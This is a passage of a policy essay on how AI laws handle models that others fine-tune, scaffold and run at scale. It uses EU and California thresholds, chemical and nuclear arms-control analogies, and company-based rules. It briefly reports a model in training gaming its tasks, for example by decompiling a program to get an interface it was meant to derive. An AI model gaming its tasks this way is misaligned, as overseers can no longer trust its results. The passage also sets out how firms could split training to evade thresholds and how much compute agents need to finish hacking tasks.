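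The design is sensible because one careless team cannot hide a failure by itself, and banks use something similar. But all four layers depend on the company, which hires the auditor and appoints the board. Infosecurity Magazine's account of the two-page text mentions no penalty for breaking it. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

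California already has a law, though it leaves most of the checking to companies. In November the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting the law into practice. The title refers to an arrangement in which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies verify their claims. *Trust but Verify* presents the law as a way to gather evidence before legislators commit to stricter rules that might soon be out of date. It recommends that California strengthen its system for evaluating models, ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

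So far, California has trusted AI companies more than it has checked them. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warns that without strong outside verification, officials may be able to enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. It quotes the expert report that inspired the law, which used the tobacco industry to show that companies can mislead the public even when contrary evidence exists. Illinois's annual audits will address part of this problem, though the company chooses its auditor. A California bill, SB 813, would have a state agency designate auditors with demonstrated expertise, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. That would at least stop companies from choosing a friendly auditor with no AI expertise.

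### An international agency for AI

National inspectors cannot check a foreign laboratory, so some researchers want to join national rules to an international body. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, starts with domestic rules under which companies would notify the government of large training runs, then submit risk assessments, and eventually need approval. Auditors would receive anonymised reports on how the largest data centres were using their chips. They could also send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be in use for a secret training run, but the auditor would learn nothing else about its work.

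An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would then help countries make their rules compatible and certify that the rules worked. Countries without a certified system could not import advanced chips. Belfield thinks this could work because few companies make the necessary equipment. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three suppliers, while each controlled nuclear good has six to 59 manufacturers.

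Being able to cut off chips would give the agency influence over countries that import them. It would have much less influence over the United States, which is home to most of the leading developers and controls many of the exports, or over China as it learns to make better chips of its own. Those two countries have the laboratories that matter most. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar flaw, since it puts the strictest duties on countries without nuclear weapons. Belfield also assumed that progress would keep depending on ever larger training runs, and conceded that big improvements in algorithms would weaken the case. Such improvements have since arrived, at least in part.

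Rosenbacke and colleagues would start with companies rather than governments. Each laboratory would first publish who has the power to stop a model, how long the model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. A company can do this alone without slowing down. The laboratories would then sign a contract giving an outside supervisor, paid from a common fund, the power to stop them from starting a training run above a set size, releasing a model above a set capability, or letting agents work outside a closed environment. Three of the four writers disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review.

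The supervisor's power to halt training or a release would take effect only when a set number of laboratories had signed. This removes the main reason not to sign first, because an early signatory gives up nothing until its rivals are bound too. The proposal acknowledges that a signatory could still withdraw or move its work to another country, and that lasting oversight needs a law. A contract among competitors to hold back products could also face the kind of antitrust suit that four companies now face over their call to slow down.

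It is difficult to decide how many laboratories must sign a contract before it takes effect. If five of seven are enough, the two that stay out may be the ones in the lead. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty avoided that problem by naming the states that had to ratify it, but it is still not in force because some of them have not done so. The Paris Agreement on climate change required ratification by at least 55 countries that together produced at least 55 percent of the world's emissions, and it took effect within a year of its adoption. A contract for AI could require a minimum number of laboratories and a minimum share of the computing used for frontier research. Computing is one of the few quantities that inspectors could plausibly measure.

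## Whether stages fit a technology built from multipurpose parts

Rules attached to stages assume that officials check the same thing people later use. This is nearly true of a land mine, which leaves the factory with its fuse and explosive in place. A general-purpose model, however, is a component that other firms build into their own products. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* compares such a model to a powerful jet engine that can go into civilian and military products alike. An inspector may therefore confirm that a company tested its model honestly and released exactly the version it tested, yet the test results may describe something that hardly anyone uses in that form.

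What a model can do in practice depends on at least four things: its weights, the scaffold around it, the computing power it may use on a task, and the number of attempts or copies working on that task. A test measures one combination of these. A law that attaches the result to the model treats the last three as fixed and usually treats later changes to the weights as minor. All four can change after the test, often without the developer's knowledge.

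### What other people can add

Reinforcement learning has greatly improved some models without changing their pretraining loss, and the firm that does it can be different from the one that did the pretraining. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company took the open weights of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and continued pretraining on mostly code. It then ran reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks, in the same scaffold its customers use. A Cursor vice-president said the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the computing used to produce the finished model, according to eWEEK's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026).

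Some researchers think reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model to choose solutions it could already find. If they are right, testers could have found many of Composer's abilities in Kimi K2.5 by trying each task many times. But Cursor found that both the model's average result and its best result out of several attempts improved during training, which suggests that it was learning to solve problems it previously could not. Testers could not have measured such new skills in the original model.

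Further training can also introduce unwanted behaviour. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the company built its next version on the same Kimi weights, with 25 times as many synthetic tasks. As the model improved, it found ways around some of the tasks. In one case it decompiled a program to recover an interface it was supposed to work out itself. Moonshot would probably not have found this in its own tests, because the behaviour emerged during Cursor's training.

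Changing the scaffold can matter as much as changing the model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects results in which researchers replaced only the scaffold, also called a harness. On a set of real software repairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68 percent with a scaffold designed for such work and 34 percent with a general-purpose one. GPT-5, at a medium reasoning setting, solved 46 percent with the first and 12 percent with the second. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) cites a comparison of six open-source scaffolds in which a single model's scores differed by up to 44 points.

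Part of a scaffold's effect on test scores comes from how well it was connected to the test. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) mentions a scaffold that scored 19.1 percent with a minimal adapter and 73.4 percent with a full one. Its own experiments on hard tasks found no scaffold that led consistently across seven models. On another benchmark it cites, five scaffolds running the same model differed by 4.9 points, while twelve models in the same scaffold differed by 16.8 points. So an official who tests the model still learns something important about any product built on it. But testers can't know in advance which scaffold is best, so they can't use only that one and treat its score as the maximum.

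The clearest recent measurements concern computing per task and come from hacking tests. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates the longest task a model can finish four times out of five, measured by the time a skilled person would need. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the estimate for the best models on narrow hacking tasks was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. No model given fewer than 30 million tokens finished the institute's simulated attack on a corporate network, which would take an expert roughly 20 hours. A tester who stopped at 10 million tokens would have reported that no model could complete the attack.

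Extra computing does not help on every task. On a health benchmark, every model levelled off within its usual budget. AISI found the largest gains where an agent can check its own work, as in hacking, where it can run an exploit and see whether it succeeds. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, using ten times as many tokens improved results by up to 59 percent and required no technical skill from the operator. For this reason, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting a model's capability over a range of budgets, especially when the aim is to find out what a well-funded user could achieve.

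Models working together further complicate regulation by stage. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether hundreds of small models running in parallel are less dangerous than one large model just because each took less computing to train. They also describe a company with a very capable agent that knows nothing secret about biological weapons and a much weaker model that does. Either might pass a test by itself, but the two together could be dangerous.

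### One model and four parties

An invented case shows how current rules handle such a chain. Firm A pretrains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and publishes the weights. Firm B adds reinforcement learning on programming tasks, using 2.5 × 10^25 operations. Firm C builds an agent scaffold around B's version, with tools, memory and repeated attempts. A customer then uses C's product to look for software flaws, either to fix them or to break in. None of the firms has ever trained a larger model.

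| Party | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | What the party can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | Full duties for a model with systemic risk | None, because the model is below 10^26 | Its own tests before release |
| Firm B | Probably none as a model provider | Probably none | How well its version writes code |
| Firm C | Light duties as the provider of an ordinary AI system | None | Customers' tasks, if C hosts the agent |
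| Customer | Few or none | None, though computer-crime law applies | Only its own use |

Firm A has the most duties in Europe because its model was trained with more than 10^25 operations, and an open licence does not remove them. The duties do not apply if A clearly excludes its model from the European market. According to the European Commission (2025), whoever then builds the model into a product sold in Europe counts as the model's provider. In that case, Firm C could have to run safety evaluations on a model that it did not train and may not understand.

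For firm B, the Commission asks whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough indicator, it checks whether the modifier used more than a third of the original training compute:

8 × 10^25 / 3 ≈ 2.7 × 10^25

B used 2.5 × 10^25, so it is just below the threshold and probably not a provider. Cursor is far above it. If a quarter of Composer 2's computing came from Kimi K2.5, Cursor's own training used about three times as much computing as Kimi K2.5's, or nine times the threshold. The indicator is not conclusive, and the European Commission notes that its guidelines do not bind the EU's highest court. An official who had seen how much B's training improved the model could still argue that the change was significant.

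Strangely, the indicator also makes B's duties depend on whether B knows or can estimate how much compute A used. If B can do neither, the Commission replaces the threshold with a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. B's modification used more than seven times that, so B would become a provider and have to evaluate the model and notify the Commission. If B knew the figure or could estimate it, the same reinforcement learning on the same weights would be almost unregulated.

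Next year B may add another 2.5 × 10^25 operations, for a total well above a third of the original. The law firm Orrick notes in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that the Commission has not specified whether successive modifications are counted together. A modifier that wanted to avoid the rules could split the work into smaller modifications. Toner and Fist gave a precedent from American banking, where a duty to report transactions above $10,000 led many people to break large sums into smaller ones. Congress eventually made it a crime to split transactions to avoid reporting.

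California's threshold fails in a different way. Together, A and B have used 1.05 × 10^26 operations on the model, which is above the state's threshold of 10^26. But the statute covers a developer only if that developer has itself used more than 10^26, and neither firm has, so the main duties probably apply to no one.

Firm C trains nothing, so no compute rule applies to it. Europe's rules for AI systems depend mainly on a system's purpose, and finding software flaws is not listed as a high-risk use. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, lists agent scaffolds among the changes that can unlock new capabilities. But the Act's rule on "substantial modification", which requires a fresh assessment, applies only to high-risk systems. Schnurr adds that a general-purpose system has no earlier assessment of its intended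 purpose to compare changes against. In 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* criticised the Act's main safety duties for covering "models" when systems and agents were becoming important sources of risk.

With invented test results, the problem becomes easier to see. Say that A will add safeguards or withhold a model if it can break into a test system in 20 percent of attempts. A's model succeeds in 2 percent, so A publishes it. B's training raises the rate to 6 percent and C's scaffold raises it to 15 percent. The customer then lets the agent try 20 times:

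1 − 0.85^20 ≈ 96 percent

No single attempt rate reached A's limit, and each firm could truthfully report a modest improvement. If the customer owns the system, the agent has done a security team's job at low cost. If not, the same work is a crime, and under current rules the customer may be the only party that knows whether it owns the system.

Nobody sees the whole chain. A doesn't know that B exists, and B may never learn that C has put its version into an agent. Such gaps in knowledge can also cause problems without an attacker. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system estimates a patient's surgical risk and others use the estimate to suggest anaesthetic doses and set alarms. A routine update that makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients can make the alarms less reliable, because it changes the numbers the alarm system receives. This can happen even though each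 supplier has followed the rules and no system has undergone a substantial modification.

The Commission has started to deal with this for high-risk uses. Under draft guidelines summarised in Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, officials would treat several connected systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person, and would assess split designs as a whole to prevent evasion of the rules. The high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and they would not cover firm C's flaw-finder. The principle is still useful because it would have officials assess the combination.

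Lawmakers could make A responsible for what B and C do. The Commission's reasoning already partly implies this. It shifts responsibility to a modifier who passes the one-third line, on the assumption that the original provider could not reasonably foresee such a large change. By the same logic, A should foresee smaller changes. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, also predicts that rules on the original developer will be necessary, because modifiers are too numerous and varied to regulate easily one by one. The original developer could, for example, restrict which modifications it permits, which is practical when customers fine-tune a model on its servers. A developer that publishes weights can only test the likely modifications beforehand, and A would have had to guess both B's training method and C's design.

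### How weapons law treats parts with peaceful uses

Governments have regulated multipurpose materials for decades. For example, manufacturers use the solvent thiodiglycol in ballpoint-pen ink and textile dyes, but it is also an ingredient of mustard gas. In the 1980s Iraq bought hundreds of tonnes of it from Western suppliers and used mustard gas against Iran. A total ban would hurt ink makers, but without any controls it would be easier for another government to make mustard gas.

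The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with multipurpose chemicals through its general purpose criterion, which covers toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients used to make them). Holders must have a permitted purpose, such as industry or farming, and the types and quantities they hold must fit that purpose. A factory with a full order book for ink can legally hold 20 tonnes of thiodiglycol, but one with 500 tonnes and no ink customers would need to justify its stock with more than its owner's stated intentions.

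The criterion also covers unlisted chemicals. The Novichok nerve agent that attackers used in Salisbury, England, in 2018 was not on the convention's lists, but it already counted as a chemical weapon because nobody could have had it there for a permitted purpose.

Governments and inspectors use the convention's lists, called schedules, mainly to decide where to look. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with almost no peaceful use, such as mustard gas. Thiodiglycol is in Schedule 2, for chemicals with some peaceful uses. A government must declare any plant that makes, processes or consumes more than a tonne of it a year, and inspectors may routinely visit plants that handle more than ten tonnes. Schedule 3 has higher limits because it covers chemicals that industry uses in very large amounts, such as phosgene, which is used to make plastics.

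Nuclear law relies more on equipment. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty may supply equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making nuclear material to countries without nuclear weapons only if international inspectors can check the material. A centrifuge rotor clearly qualifies, but ordinary machinery is harder to classify. After the Gulf War showed how much of it Iraq had bought for its bomb programme, the main exporters agreed in 1992 on a second list, for dual-use goods. Even experts misjudge such goods. In 2002 the US government claimed that aluminium tubes ordered by Iraq were for centrifuges, but they were for rockets.

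Catch-all export rules can cover any unlisted product, depending on what the seller knows about the buyer. A European exporter needs a licence for such a product if the authorities have warned it that the buyer may want the product for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. An exporter that knows of such a purpose itself must report it. American rules also apply to exporters who had reason to know.

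#### What could carry over

Thiodiglycol is easier to control than a general model because it is fairly harmless until someone processes it further, which requires a plant that inspectors can find. A model needs no further processing to cause harm. Mondaq attributes Claude Mythos's hacking ability to its broader ability to understand and change complex software.

The general purpose criterion therefore fails for weights, as it does for training runs. Quantity doesn't separate legitimate users from criminals, because a bank and a criminal gang each need one copy. The criterion works much better for how people use agents. If a customer directs an agent at 40 systems with their owners' permission, the "types and quantities" fit a security test. Trying stolen passwords on 4,000 strangers' systems fits no permitted purpose. A ban drafted this way would apply regardless of the model's training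 compute, so better algorithms could not make it obsolete.

Current AI laws have something like schedules but mostly lack a general criterion behind them. The convention covers chemicals that are missing from its schedules, but California's statute doesn't cover a company whose models were all trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Europe has a partial backstop, because the Commission can designate a model below its threshold. Schedules for AI also become outdated quickly. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, as of April 2026, the Commission had not committed to updating its threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to and tens of models were about to pass it. The convention's members added nothing to their schedules for over 20 years, until the Salisbury attack, but chemistry changes more slowly than AI does.

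Lists of specially designed equipment could cover a scaffold sold for breaking into other people's computers. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control group of about 40 countries, took a similar approach when it added tools for creating and controlling "intrusion software" to its control list. Security researchers protested that the wording would cover their everyday work, since people who defend networks also write exploits and send them abroad. In 2017 the group added exemptions for reporting flaws and responding to attacks. A list for AI agents would probably need the same exemptions, and many sellers would claim them.

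The catch-all approach is the most promising for a general model because it does not require anyone to separate harmful skills from useful ones. Firm C, or a developer that hosts its own model, would have to refuse or report a customer if it knew, or had reason to know, that the customer meant to attack somebody. The trigger in the AI Agent Accountability Act is much broader because it depends on whether a developer had reason to know that its agent could hack, and almost every developer of a good coding agent will soon have reason to know that.

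A catch-all rule still works only if a seller deals with the customer. Firm A has thousands of downloaders and knows nothing about any of them. Once Firm A has published its weights, the rule can apply to the firm only if it also provides support or custom versions to someone suspicious.

### Regulating the company instead

Entity-based regulation, the main alternative and the one Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer, avoids the question of what counts as the same model. As an illustration, they suggest a trigger of $1 billion in company research spending, either in the previous calendar year or planned for the current one. A legislature could choose another sum or count only spending on computing.

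Their best argument is that a law requiring a report for each new model has to define "new", which is hard because companies often produce models by fine-tuning, combining and scaffolding old ones. A broad definition would require a report for every small adjustment, while a narrow one would miss important changes. Under their scheme, a covered company would report at regular intervals whether any of its models or systems had shown major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies. It would also report any big decision likely to raise capability or risk substantially, whether the company called the result a new model, an update or a new product.

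A rule for the whole company can also cover risks that belong to no single model, such as a pair of models that are dangerous only together, poor vetting of staff, or the theft of a training method. Company-wide rules also work well when one model helps build the next, because the company stays the same. A law triggered by a model can still cover some of these matters. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe such a hybrid as a sensible intermediate step. California's law is close to it, since training one large model brings the developer's security and internal use under the law.

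They answer the most obvious objection, that a company could split its spending among subsidiaries, by pointing out that banking and labour law already treat companies under common control as one. This seems right, because very few firms spend on this scale and regulators would notice if one suddenly split into six units spending $900 million each.

A more serious weakness is that dangerous models may come from firms that spend much less. On 50,000 chips like those in the earlier training example, firm A's run takes about 46 days, or 56 million chip-hours. At a rental price of $2.50 an hour it costs:

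56,000,000 × $2.50 = $140 million

Firm A would also pay for staff, experiments and failed runs, but its total spending could stay well below $1 billion. Firm B's reinforcement learning would cost about $44 million at the same price, and Firm C might consist of a dozen programmers. The billion-dollar rule would therefore miss all three firms in the invented case. Lowering the threshold to $100 million might cover Firm A, but it would also cover many firms that train nothing dangerous.

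Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer if very dangerous abilities spread to many firms behind the frontier. Strict limits on possessing and using strong models might then become necessary, but they would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan favour large investments in making infrastructure harder to attack. A company-based law may also do little about a foreign developer that publishes its model's weights, since a government can't easily inspect a company that has no staff or assets in its territory.

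Their scheme is probably better than a compute threshold at covering the few companies that build the strongest models. It suits training, internal use and security, where one company controls what happens. It does little after the model leaves that company, when B, C and the customer start work.

### Overlapping rules that each leak

The computer scientist Thomas Reinhold took a different approach in a 2022 book chapter, *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*. He drew lessons from existing treaties, then asked which phases in the life cycle of military AI offer a starting point for arms control. With this method, arms control doesn't have to depend on a single phase. It fits best where one organisation is responsible from design to retirement, as when an army orders targeting software, trains it, fields it and eventually replaces it. An army that buys firm C's agent instead may have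 no contact with firms A or B, which will have finished their part of the life cycle before the purchase.

Supporters of stage rules can still reply that a leaky rule is worth having if other rules catch much of what gets past it. Banks work this way, with locks, cameras, audits and criminal law, none of which is enough alone. Here is how the argument might go if A hosted its model instead of publishing it. Of 1,000 people who want to misuse the model, customer checks and filters stop 70 percent, account monitoring stops 60 percent of the rest, and their targets' defences stop half of those who remain:

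1,000 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 60 attacks

Together, the three mediocre barriers prevent 94 percent of the attacks. If A publishes the weights, the first two barriers both disappear, and 500 attacks succeed. The barriers' effects multiply only if no single event can remove several of them at once, as open-weight release does here.

Attackers can also switch models. If A hosts its model but a rival has published an equally good one, the 880 people whom A's checks stopped can use the rival's instead. Half of them succeed, which adds 440 attacks to the original 60 and brings the total back to 500. In this simple model, A's precautions achieve nothing once a free substitute exists. In practice they still help, because some attackers are lazy or clumsy and the best open models are usually some months behind. The overlapping rules then mainly provide delay, which is valuable if defenders use it to repair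 software.

Smugglers sometimes get past nuclear export controls too, but they still need scarce bomb material. The nearest equivalent for a published model is the computing needed to run it, which *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* includes among the inputs regulators could monitor. Small attacks use too little computing to stand out. Cursor sells Composer 2.5 for $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens. At those prices, the 50 million tokens that gave the best models a 14-hour horizon in the British tests would cost between $25 and $125. Stronger models cost more, but a regulator would still not notice one such customer among millions.

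Rules for separate parts can work if officials also check the assembled product. In aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies an engine, then certifies the aircraft with that engine installed, before the aircraft carries passengers. Each firm is responsible for its own part, and a different firm that later makes a major change to the aircraft's design needs a supplemental certificate for the change.

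For AI, a similar rule could limit how far a test result applies. A's report would state the weights, scaffold, token budget and number of attempts that testers used, and how the results changed as the budget grew. Anyone who went well beyond those conditions for commercial customers, as B and C did, would have to test the combination for a few named dangers. The trigger would be a measured gain in a dangerous skill, so B could not avoid the rule by training in instalments, nor C by doing no training. B and C would need to send their results to the same office as A, because otherwise each set of results could look reassuring on its own without anyone comparing them.

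The difficulty is that there are so many firms. There are few aircraft makers, but Alibaba's Qwen models alone have more than 113,000 derivatives. Even at $10,000 each, testing them all would cost more than $1 billion, and most of that would be spent on harmless hobby projects. A government could limit the duty to firms that sell agents able to run code on other computers, and exempt products with few customers. That would cover firm C, which has a business to protect and an address inspectors can visit, but it would miss an attacker who downloads B's weights and writes a scaffold at home.
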